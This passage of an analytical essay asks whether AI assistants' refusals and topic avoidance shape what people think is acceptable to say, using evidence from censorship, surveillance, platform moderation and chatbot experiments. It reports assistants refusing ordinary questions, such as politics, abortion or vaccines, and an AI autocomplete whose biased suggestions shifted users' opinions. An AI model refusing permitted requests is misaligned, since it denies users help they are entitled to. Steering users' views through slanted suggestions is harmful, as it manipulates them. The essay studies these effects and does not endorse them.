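The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the imagined motive accounted for less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that what a model does shapes what users believe it should do. That would matter here because it would mean people take their standards from the assistant. But the participants were rating the response in front of them, so the result could just as well mean that people like getting answers, even when they are pretending to have bad intentions.

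The direction of the effect also goes against the worry. Someone who took a refusal as a sign that the question was improper should think the refusal fairly appropriate, but these participants thought it inappropriate. However, hardly anyone doubts that it is acceptable to ask about vaccines or a balanced diet, so refusing such questions just looks silly. The study can't show what happens when people are less sure whether a question is acceptable.

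*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and least appropriate, and generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. Users may therefore be least likely to infer from a diversion that a topic is unacceptable, because a satisfied user has little reason to wonder why the assistant changed the subject.

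*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and choose the better response. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Neither kind of refusal gives the user anything useful, so the gap suggests that users care about the reason for a refusal. Pasch argues that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user's intentions. However, the two kinds of refusal followed different prompts, so some of the gap may reflect what people had asked for.

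Ethical refusals did less badly when the prompt was clearly about something sensitive, such as illegal activity. Users seem to have judged the refusals by their own sense of what was acceptable, whereas the worry is that refusals shape that sense. The ratings in Zheng and colleagues' study fit this interpretation. Neither study measured what people thought others would find acceptable, so a user could have voted against a refusal and still come away thinking the subject was touchier than they had realised.

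### Four ways to read the same refusal

If an assistant tells someone it can't help with a question about whether their country should accept more refugees, the person might conclude that the subject is taboo, that the company is nervous, that the system has made a mistake, or that the assistant suspects them of something. Jackson and Williams ran into a similar problem with the robot Pepper. They found that people considered it more permissible to knock over a computer, but they couldn't tell whether people had decided that damaging equipment was fine, that these computers were unimportant, or that the robot's maker must have had a good reason.

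The four readings of a refusal lead to different behaviour, which gives researchers a way to separate them.

| Reading | What the user would probably do next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject is taboo | Drop it, and raise it less with other people | Higher estimates of how many people would find the question improper |
| The company is nervous | Try another company's assistant | An expectation that rival assistants would answer |
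| The system made a mistake | Rephrase the question | No lasting effect once a second attempt works |
| The assistant suspects the user | Explain why they are asking | A strong effect on the person refused, but little on someone watching |

The readings can overlap. A company is usually nervous because it expects somebody to be offended, so a user who blames the company may still conclude that many people are sensitive about refugees. A user who feels accused may grow more careful around other people without thinking that the subject is taboo. In Zheng and colleagues' ratings, flat refusals raised frustration by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale compared with full answers, and feelings of being bothered, hurt or distressed by 1.6. This is a slight hint that users are more annoyed than hurt, which fits a refusal seen as a mistake or a company's overcaution better than one seen as an accusation.

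How much a refusal should change someone's mind depends on when they expect assistants to refuse. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that people around them regard a subject as taboo. If they expect an assistant to refuse 60% of taboo subjects and 30% of acceptable ones, a refusal doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, raising their estimate to 33%. If they think the company avoids all politics, a refusal is equally likely whether or not the subject is taboo, so their estimate stays at 20%. A second refusal from the same assistant should add little, because the same rule probably produced both. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning suggests that users learn more from selective avoidance than from blanket avoidance. If an assistant talks openly about Gaza but refuses to discuss abortion, as Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly did in one audit, its users have more reason to think that abortion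 is taboo.

A proper experiment would need at least three groups: one that gets an answer, one that gets a refusal, and one that only reads the question. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether the refusal had made the question seem less acceptable or the answer had made it seem more acceptable, the same problem the cash-box experiment had. A fourth group could get an error message, to separate the effect of being refused from that of getting no answer. Researchers would ask everyone how many of their neighbours would mind the question, and only then ask the refused group why they thought the assistant had declined, because asking that first might suggest a taboo. It would also help to vary the stated reason. If people treat refusals as evidence of what society accepts, "this isn't appropriate" should shift their estimates more than "our company's policy doesn't allow this".

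The choice of participants and topics may matter more than any of this. Most American adults already have a fair idea of how the people around them feel about abortion. A teenager with a question about sex, or someone who has just moved to a country and wonders whether people there discuss religion at work, knows much less about what others find acceptable and may be too embarrassed to ask anyone else. If anyone mistakes a refusal for a social rule, it will probably be people like them. An experiment that recruited only settled adults and asked only about familiar controversies could easily miss this effect.

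## What happened when censors, platforms and surveillance discouraged a subject?

Governments and social media companies have discouraged subjects on a far larger scale than any AI assistant has, and researchers have sometimes measured how people responded. The results vary widely. When China blocked one popular app, millions of people began to access material that had been censored for years. But when researchers gave students in Beijing free access to the same kind of material, most ignored it. Most of these studies measured what people read or posted, so they are only indirect evidence about what people say to a friend.

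### Students who didn't want forbidden news

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when they can suddenly get round censorship. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, roughly 330 of whom already paid for a tool to get past the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. They gave a random selection of the others a good tool of this kind, free for 18 months, that took less than a minute to set up. Nearly half of the students who got only the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

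Some students received four months of encouragement along with the tool. For the first two months, newsletters told them about blocked sites such as the Chinese edition of the New York Times. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers on that site's front page, such as the share of China's groundwater that was polluted. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

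The reading also left the students more knowledgeable about censored events, less trusting of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy, but no more likely to plan to protest. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the tool and the encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

Fear doesn't seem to explain why the other students stayed away. Chen and Yang told students that the tool logged their browsing, but 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once. Before the experiment, the researchers also asked half the students directly whether they distrusted the central government, and asked the other half in a way that hid each person's answer. Almost the same share expressed distrust in both groups (68.9% and 69.7%). Most of these students distrusted their government and would say so in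 a confidential survey, but they weren't curious about the news it blocked.

Chen and Yang's explanation is that students underestimated what they were missing. After a few months of reading foreign news, they trusted it more and were willing to pay more for it. In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Yang says people have long treated censorship as a matter of supply, but that demand matters too: "We need to tell people where to look."

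If assistants worked the same way, the harm from avoiding a subject could continue after they started discussing it. Someone who got vague answers to questions about religion in 2024 may have stopped asking, and so won't find out that a newer model would answer them properly. That person would have lost curiosity rather than learned that religion is taboo, but would also be unlikely to bring it up.

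But the students had grown up with censored newspapers, television and social media, whereas an assistant is only one source among many. An American whose assistant won't give a view on abortion still hears about it often. The comparison fits better in China, where assistants avoid the same subjects as other media. Elsewhere, it might fit a subject that someone is too embarrassed to raise with anyone except an assistant.

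The experiment also measured how much students learned from their roommates. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang consider this effect small. In their simulation, giving the tool to many more students without encouragement wouldn't spread the news across the student population, but giving every student both the tool and encouragement would. They could only observe roommates, so they may have missed conversations with other friends.

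### When a block sends people looking

Censorship can also have the opposite effect. In April 2016, some students in the Beijing experiment noticed that China had blocked The Economist over its coverage of the country's leaders and began spending significantly more time on the magazine's site.

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from a 2018 study by the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts counted Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who carried on needed a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a day.

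People who used a VPN to reach Instagram could also use it to reach other blocked sites. On the day the government blocked Instagram, the number of people in mainland China joining Twitter, which had been blocked since 2009, rose by more than 600%. Blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, including pages about the Tiananmen crackdown and China's leaders, drew about 160,000 extra views, though Hobbs and Roberts couldn't tell which of those readers were in mainland China. The protests themselves don't explain the increase in Twitter sign-ups well, because it didn't start when they did and there was no similar increase in Hong Kong.

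Few of the newcomers were looking for politics. Almost 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to entertainers or athletes. But within a day or so, they were mentioning politics in Hong Kong about as often as established users did. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died three years later, about three times as many people who had joined Twitter in the week of the block discussed his death as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so the average newcomer was roughly half as likely to discuss him as other new users were, but the total was still higher.

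Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. The block did reduce use of Instagram, since nearly half of its users in China gave up on it. But it backfired because the users who refused to give it up gained access to much more than Instagram.

They expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden enough to interrupt a habit, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for getting round the block. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, possibly to wean people off it. A crisis can also motivate people to get round censorship without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic led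 more people to evade the firewall, and they then came across sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

An assistant's refusal should usually cause little loss or backlash, because substitutes are easy to find. The refusal can be sudden and obvious, and nobody gets punished for looking elsewhere, but someone whose assistant won't write a post about reparations can open another company's assistant in a few seconds and is unlikely to come across other censored material along the way. The exception is a sudden change in something people rely on. Someone who had regularly asked GPT-5 about medication abortion before September 2025 would have had a habit that a refusal could interrupt, whereas someone whose assistant has always avoided a subject may never have formed one.

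### Fear of being watched

In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether Snowden's June 2013 leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a *chilling effect*, meaning a drop in lawful speech or reading caused by fear of being watched or punished. He tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the leaks, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

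Readership might have been falling anyway, so Penney also fitted a trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. On this analysis, views dropped immediately by just under 25%, and a steady monthly rise became a monthly decline.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used Penney's work in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the government paid a statistician to challenge it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), the statistician points out that 35 of the 48 articles reached their highest readership before May 2013. Without the article on Hamas, total views peaked in April, two months before Snowden's leaks. Penney assumed that the trend changed in June, so his method could attribute a decline that began earlier to the leaks. Views of Wikipedia's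 home page, which nobody had reason to be afraid of viewing, also fell after June 2013. From 2015 onwards, the terrorism articles had about as many views in many months as in the busiest months before the leaks.

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. An article could have had its best month in 2012 because of a news story and still have lost frightened readers in June 2013. The later recovery might partly reflect new attacks, since one peak came around the time of the November 2015 Paris attacks. But the April peak is a serious problem, because the Boston Marathon bombing happened that month. Interest in terrorism would have surged in April and then faded even without Snowden's disclosures.

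Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answers that Salzberg looked at the wrong articles. Salzberg had plotted four country articles, including Pakistan and Iran, which survey participants had rated among the least sensitive. Views of the four articles rated most sensitive all rose until June and then dropped, as we would expect from a chilling effect. However, those articles were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", and a bombing would also lead people to read most of them. The ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views in April, nearly three times the average of the months on either side. Penney replaced that figure with the average and found the same pattern, but this doesn't remove any extra interest that remained in May.

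Some chilling effect seems likely, though its size is very uncertain and there is little sign that it lasted. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues cite Marthews and Tucker, who studied Google searches in 41 countries and found fewer searches for sensitive terms after the Snowden leaks. But the people who avoided Wikipedia pages after the leaks feared what someone might do with a record of their reading, and an assistant's refusal doesn't pose that threat.

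Festic and colleagues' 2026 experiment avoids the problem of outside events. Over six weeks, 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a notice about data use and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, they were randomly given either a version that mentioned data collection (70% of the time) or one that didn't. For example, some people read about new abortion bans in US states, while others read that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used in connection with a ban.

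When people got the version about data collection, they rated their comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less comfortable searching for information and answering personal questions. If half would otherwise have been comfortable doing each, about 47% would be comfortable searching and 44% answering personal questions. These effects are small, and the one on sharing opinions varied from person to person. A few people apparently became more comfortable, perhaps because they resented being watched.

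The articles increased people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, which seems too small to explain why people became 0.17 points less comfortable. Both versions of an article covered the same sensitive topic, but the angle could differ, as it did in the abortion example, and that may account for part of the drop. If so, the chilling effect of surveillance is smaller than 0.17 points. However, participants in follow-up discussions said they held back less in the study than in everyday life, because they trusted the university that ran it.

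Part of the worry about assistants is that their effects could build up with repetition, but the experiment found little sign of this. People who received more of the data-collection articles were slightly less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.2 points over the six weeks. These results are only weak evidence that chilling effects don't build up, because most people received a similar number of the articles, which makes a cumulative effect hard to detect.

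Festic and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff that comes closer to an AI assistant's refusal. She showed 540 Americans a website feature that suggested either surveillance (a privacy notice about cookies) or censorship (content moderation). Both made people feel worse, but only the surveillance notice led to chilling effects. A refusal is much more like moderation than surveillance, so this result suggests that refusals would annoy people more than silence them.

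Assistants can still chill speech through surveillance, because companies keep records of conversations. Someone who worries that prosecutors might read their questions about abortion has a reason to stop asking. That reason is just as strong when the assistant answers every question in full, so changing how often it refuses would not remove it.

### Coded words

Social media platforms use software to find posts that break their rules, and users have learned to get round it. On TikTok, many people say "unalive" instead of "kill" or "commit suicide", because they believe the platform will show a video that contains the usual words to fewer people. WBUR's *How algorithms are changing the way we talk* (2026) traces the word to a children's Spider-Man cartoon. The linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, a public radio programme in Illinois, that the word caught on among TikTok users who needed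 a way to tell their stories and share resources about mental health.

These people kept talking about suicide, and moderation changed only the word they used for it. Such coded language, known as algospeak, is fairly good evidence that people who care about a subject will find a way to discuss it.

Some of these words have also moved into offline settings, according to an interview published by the University of Illinois, and Scientific American reports the same of "unalive". Aleksic's favourite example is the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle, which used the word in a 2024 display about Kurt Cobain's death. This is the clearest known case of automated moderation changing how people talk offline, but the evidence consists of examples and linguists' impressions. Nobody seems to have measured how often people use such words in conversation.

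It is also unclear how words like "unalive" affect conversations. A teenager who says "unalive" to a parent has still raised the subject of suicide, and may have found that easier with a less frightening word. The teenager may equally have come to think "suicide" is an improper word. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how they feel about saying "suicide" and compare heavy TikTok users with similar people who use it less.

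According to *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, platforms such as TikTok publish no list of suppressed words, so people who make videos have to guess. They avoid obvious risks such as swearing, drugs and self-harm, but also neighbouring subjects, including race, mental health and politics, "just in case". The column says this leads to self-censorship as well as the inventive wording known as algospeak.

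Someone who runs into an unexplained limit can't tell where it ends, and so stays well back from it. People fear that users will react in much the same way to an assistant that refuses without giving a reason. But a video-maker who guesses wrong can lose viewers and income, so caution makes sense, whereas someone who asks an assistant the wrong question loses a few seconds. Assistant users also have no audience, so any coded words they use with an assistant are less likely to spread to other people.

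### Less politics on Facebook and Instagram

In February 2021, Meta said it would show less political content in Facebook feeds. It had applied the policy worldwide by July 2022 and began to reverse it in January 2025, according to *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, a study of Italian parliamentarians' Facebook pages. In 2024 Meta also stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads unless users opted in.

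Meta's reasons for limiting political content resemble the incentives of AI developers. In a post quoted by The Conversation, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that any extra engagement or revenue from politics was "not at all worth the scrutiny" and negativity that came with it. Meta also said that users wanted less politics. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Meta softened its plan after harsher limits proved less popular in tests, which suggests that users still wanted some.

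The policy had a large effect on news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations. Likes and other reactions to those posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a comparison group of 21 pages unrelated to news rose, so a general decline of Facebook can't explain the difference. Reactions to news picked up again after Meta changed course in 2025, which makes the policy a better explanation for at least much of the fall than people growing tired of news.

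The evidence for Instagram is weaker. Fortune (2024) reported on a study by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, which found that the reach of five prominent progressive accounts, including Hillary Clinton's, fell by an average of 65% in the months after the new limits. Five accounts, all progressive, are too few to show what happened across the platform. Accountable Tech also describes a period when the setting reverted to limiting politics each time a user reopened the app, which Meta called an error. Users who had asked for political posts would have had no obvious sign that they had stopped getting them.

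Instagram gave people who post for a living a reason to avoid politics. It told them that political posts could stop it from recommending their accounts, and it let them see which posts were causing the problem so they could delete them. An article in The Conversation called this a chilling effect. It probably was one for some people, but the article supports the claim with an argument rather than a count of posts that people deleted or never wrote.

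Mosseri said when he announced the reversal that many people had asked for political content and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around it (The Washington Times, 2025). Users could now choose to see less, a standard amount or more, with the standard amount as the default (Engadget, *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*). By September 2025, Meta was promising in *Our Approach to Political Content* to treat political posts more like any others.

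Donnelly, in *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs*, found that Meta's policy reversal hadn't brought news publishers the extra traffic they had hoped for. This is consistent with the rise in reactions, because people can react to a post without clicking through to the publisher's website. Some readers may have lost the habit of following news links while Facebook was hiding them, a habit the Beijing students had never acquired. They may also have moved to other apps, or Facebook may still favour posts that keep people on Facebook.

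All these figures measure what people saw and clicked, not whether they talked less about politics at home or at work. People could easily have kept discussing what they heard on television or from each other. Data on conversation would be valuable because Meta's policy lasted almost four years and probably affected far more people than AI assistants' avoidance of politics does. Evidence that a 78% drop in reactions to news had measurably reduced conversation would make the case for worrying about assistants much stronger.

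Facebook also differs from an assistant because its users don't ask for a particular post and get turned down, so most of them would never have known what was missing. The policy was therefore closer to an unnoticed deflection than to a refusal, and it gave users little they could take as a sign of what other people find acceptable.

### When people go quiet, carry on or push back

People held back most clearly when they had something to lose, such as their privacy or their audience. They also read less about a subject when it was missing from almost everything around them, as in Beijing. An American whose assistant declines to take a side on abortion doesn't face such a loss and can still find the subject discussed elsewhere.

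Even a serious threat doesn't always silence people. Mak and colleagues, in a study listed by Festic and colleagues, surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after a national security law took effect. The law had no direct effect on how much people expressed themselves. The government's opponents were more afraid of it, but they responded by guarding their privacy more carefully and became more politically active. After a law against online hate speech came into force in Germany, Maaß and colleagues found slightly more deleted comments on ten public Facebook pages for two months, but no other sign of self-censorship. If laws backed by police and fines can have so little effect on what people say, a chatbot's polite refusal would have to influence them by some means other than threat.

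| What people did | When it happened | Where an assistant might have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read or said less | They faced a personal cost, or the subject was missing nearly everywhere | In China, or with a subject the user can't raise with anyone else |
| Carried on much as before | They cared about the subject and had an easy way round the limit | When a user can switch to a search engine or another assistant |
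| Looked for more | A sudden block interrupted a habit, with no good substitute and little risk in evading it | When a company abruptly restricts an assistant that people depend on |

The case in the third row is probably the rarest with assistants, because people seldom depend on an assistant for a contested subject. The case in the first row matters more than the one in the second, although it covers fewer people.

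A user can learn from an assistant that a subject is off limits only if they notice the avoidance. But a user who notices it can also go elsewhere, as the Instagram users and the people on TikTok did, and then the avoidance has little effect on them. Users who don't notice have no reason to look for a way round it, but they also get no signal about what others accept. Avoidance can affect them only more slowly, by leaving them with less to say about a subject or less interest in it. Refusals are therefore most likely to teach a norm when users notice them but don't try to get round them, perhaps out of embarrassment, and none of these studies looked at people in that situation.

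## Does talking with an assistant change what people later say to each other?

An assistant that avoids a topic could make people quieter about it even without changing their sense of what others accept. Someone who has an unpopular view but no good reason to give for it may decide to say nothing, and an assistant that avoids the topic won't supply a reason. People can also use an assistant to talk in private, which may lead them to say more to each other, or less. Researchers have tested parts of both possibilities, but none of the experiments included an assistant that avoided the topic.

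### A reason to point to

A Democrat who opposes the movement to defund the police risks looking racist to other liberals by saying so. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such people speak more freely when they can point to a reason. Participants, who were Democrats and independents, read a Washington Post article in which a Princeton professor argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. The researchers then invited them to join a campaign against defunding the police. Over two rounds in 2021 and 2022, 1,058 people joined and chose whether to let the campaign post a tweet from their accounts.

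Every tweet announced that the person had joined and linked to the article. Half the tweets said the person had seen the article before joining, and the other half said after. Both versions were true because the researchers had shown everyone the article twice. When the tweet said "before", 66% agreed to post it, compared with 55% when it said "after". Everyone had read the same evidence, so persuasion can't explain the gap. The word "before" let followers believe that the evidence had led the person to join, an effect Bursztyn and colleagues call social cover.

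Cover made no clear difference to tweets about protecting the Amazon rainforest or ending daylight saving time, which few people expect to be attacked for supporting. It made a larger difference among Republicans and independents who had joined a campaign to deport all illegal immigrants from Mexico. Their cover was a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit more violent crime than citizens.

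The researchers also showed the tweets to other Democrats and independents, who could, at no cost to themselves, deny a $1 bonus to a person who had agreed to post one. They were slightly less likely to deny the bonus when the person had cover.

| What people did | Tweet said "after" | Tweet said "before" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to tweet against defunding the police | 55% | 66% |
| Agreed to tweet for deportation | 47% | 64% |
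| Denied a bonus to someone tweeting against defunding | 47% | 40% |
| Denied a bonus to someone tweeting for deportation | 80% | 74% |

Cover works by making a statement weaker evidence about the person who makes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 prejudiced people and 12 unprejudiced people would publicly oppose defunding if nobody knew of any evidence for that view. A listener who heard one of them would be right to see a 40% chance that the speaker was prejudiced. If a well-known article then leads 20 more unprejudiced people to speak, only 8 of the 40 speakers are prejudiced, and the chance falls to 20%. That lower suspicion makes it easier for other moderate people to speak too.

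The reason may need to look respectable. When the researchers removed the words about Princeton and scientific evidence from the tweet but kept the link to the same article, the gap in people's stated willingness to post it fell from 11 points to 5, though the experiment was too small to establish that this fall was real. Cover may also help most when opinion is divided, since nearly all of its effect came from people who thought that between 30% and 70% of their followers supported defunding.

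The researchers never posted any of the tweets, because they had promised to do so only after surveying people in every US county and they recruited too few people. Still, participants had reason to think that their followers might see what they chose. Cover probably matters less between friends, who already have some idea of whether the speaker is a racist and can ask what they mean.

### Could an assistant take that cover away?

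People would probably say less if they had no reason to give, but these experiments don't show how much less, because everyone in them had one. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked 402 other Democrats to choose between a tweet that linked to the article and one that gave no reason, about 85% chose the one with the link. An assistant that refused to supply arguments could leave some people without a reason to give.

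This would seldom happen at present, because most leading models supply such arguments and anyone can find a newspaper article without an assistant. Suppose one in ten of the people who would have cited the article could have found it only through an assistant that refused to help. If each of them became 11 points less likely to speak, the whole group would become about 1 point less likely to speak on average. The one in ten is a guess, and losing an argument altogether might lower the likelihood of speaking by more than the 11 points seen when people had the argument but no cover.

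An assistant's answer by itself also gives people rather poor cover for voicing an unpopular view. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a reason protects a speaker only if others think the speaker could have come across it by chance. If only bigots would know an argument, others will infer that a speaker who cites it is a bigot. Someone who says that ChatGPT gave them five arguments against defunding the police has more or less admitted to asking for them. A person who asked a neutral question and got both sides has a better excuse. Someone whose assistant led them to the Washington Post can cite the newspaper without mentioning the assistant.

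This suggests that avoidance could also do harm by making people look more extreme for mentioning an argument. If every assistant refused to state the argument and the newspapers ignored it too, anyone who knew it would have had to go looking for it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that something like this helps explain why China's Great Firewall works so well although people can get round it fairly easily. The students in Beijing had little interest in blocked news, but even a curious student who read it would have had trouble explaining where they had heard it. In countries with a free press, assistants can't have this effect on their own.

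Giving speakers more cover isn't always good. The Carlson clip made it easier to call for mass deportation, and a false claim can protect a speaker as well as a true one if listeners think the speaker believed it. An assistant that supplies arguments for every side will help some people say things that their neighbours have good reason not to want to hear.

### Words that an assistant suggests

Noelle-Neumann thought the media gave people the words to defend a position. AI writing tools also do this, by suggesting text, and their suggestions affect what people write. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to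 produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

A larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had over 2,500 people write short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see the AI finish the sentence with an argument that the Constitution forbids it. People who got biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was apparently enough to shift people's views. About three quarters of the people who had AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and a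 warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce the effect.

Both studies included people who wrote without any AI, and they are the closest match to someone whose assistant avoids the subject. They managed to write their essays and expressed their own opinions. So even if supplying words changes what people say, withholding them may not. On this evidence, people whose assistant avoids the death penalty are steered less and lose little.

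However, the researchers had asked everyone to write something, so these studies couldn't count people who would have given up at home because they couldn't find the words. The essays also went to researchers, so participants didn't risk losing friends over what they wrote.

### Preparing for a disagreement

Only one of these experiments recorded what people later said to another person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students prepare for a discussion by talking with a chatbot about whether economic growth can help protect the environment. One version of the chatbot always agreed with the student, another always disagreed, and a third gave an argument for each side. The students then spent about ten minutes discussing the same question by text with a research assistant, whom they believed to be another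 participant. The research assistant followed a script, disagreeing with them at first and gradually moving towards a compromise.

Two coders sorted the students' replies to this person into agreement, disagreement and unclear.

| Chatbot used to prepare | Agreed | Disagreed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| Gave both sides | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Always disagreed | 31% | 14% | 55% |

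Students who had practised with the agreeable chatbot were more agreeable, even though the person they were talking to was arguing against them. They disagreed openly about as often as everyone else, so the extra agreement replaced vague replies rather than objections. Only the difference between the agreeable and disagreeable chatbot groups was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated 502 exchanges as independent when they came from 83 people, some of whom are presumably more agreeable than others.

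The chatbot that gave both sides is the most relevant because it behaved much as today's assistants do when asked about abortion. Students who had used it were about as ready to disagree with a person as those whose chatbot had taken a side. They also trusted it more than other students trusted the disagreeable chatbot. The group had only 29 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that a neutral assistant makes people timid.

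After talking with the disagreeable chatbot, 59% of students changed their stated position, compared with 31% of those who had heard both sides. Arguing with an assistant may therefore leave people less sure of what they think when they later talk with others, and so probably more sensitive to the opinions around them.

Song and colleagues chose a question that few people consider part of their identity, and they warn that the results may not apply to politics or religion. The students had also signed up to have the discussion. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how people talk once a subject has come up, but not about whether they would bring it up, which is mainly what worries people about assistants.

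### Willingness to talk again, and how long effects last

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* comes closer to that question, because its participants said how willing they would be to have more conversations with the political group their chatbot had represented. The fairest comparison is between people whose chatbot represented their own party, since they were all answering about the same group. Those whose chatbot had disagreed with them were less willing to have more conversations with that group than those whose chatbot had agreed. A disappointing conversation with a chatbot can apparently make people less willing to talk with the group it represents.

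That effect may not carry over to refusals, even though users find them disappointing too. The researchers had presented this chatbot as a Democrat or a Republican. An ordinary assistant that declines to discuss immigration speaks for no party, so its users have less reason to expect the same treatment from their neighbours. The researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, and by then nearly all the differences in how they felt about the two parties had disappeared. The second survey didn't repeat the question about future conversations, so nobody knows whether that reluctance lasted.

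The changes reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* lasted longer. People rated how immoral an action was, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, and then discussed it with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. When the chatbot tried to lower ratings, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale straight after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it tried to raise them, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The further change over the two weeks was small enough to be chance, so it is safer to say that the effect persisted than that it grew.

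The chatbot may not have caused all of this. It argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate a second time. The comparison scenarios had average ratings close to the middle, where upward and downward movements would largely cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but with 47 people at the follow-up, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

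If the effect is real, a single conversation can still affect someone's opinion when the subject comes up at a family gathering two weeks later. But a refusal gives people no argument to remember, and someone can change their mind about nepotism without becoming any more or less likely to mention it.

### A listener that can't shun anyone

People may tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell anyone else, because it can't gossip about them at work or stop inviting them to things. Assistants would then help people say what they otherwise keep to themselves, at least in private.

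*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that seemed to remember its users with one that treated them as strangers. Some participants said they were more at ease than they would have been with a human. One felt comfortable because "the chatbot wasn't a real person", and others were glad not to burden anybody with their troubles. But some felt less close to the chatbot because it had nothing personal to share. These are individual participants' comments, so they can't show how much more people disclose to a chatbot than to a friend.

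People confide in assistants even though they doubt that the conversations are private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They thought it more sensitive than their emails or their religious or political views. Many had nevertheless discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT. The convenience of asking, or the relief of not facing another person, evidently mattered more to them than the fear that somebody might read the conversation later.

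The subjects in that survey were more personal than political, but the two can overlap. A woman who asks about her options after an unplanned pregnancy is asking about both her health and one of the most contested topics in American politics. If she came to an assistant because it wouldn't judge her, and it refuses and calls her request inappropriate, she loses what she came for. That might harm her more than it would harm someone who only wanted help with a tweet.

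### Minority views in groups

AI can also speak up for people who are reluctant to. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot that played devil's advocate during a group decision amplified minority views and made people feel safer speaking. They also cite DebateBot, which was built to draw out the quieter members of a discussion. These systems presumably help because a person who shares the chatbot's objection is no longer alone in raising it.

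A group might then hear the objection without any member admitting to sharing it. Suppose three people on a committee of eight privately dislike a plan, and a chatbot makes the case against it. Hearing the argument may improve the committee's decision, but if the three still say nothing, each of them may go on thinking that nobody else agrees, so the pluralistic ignorance would remain.

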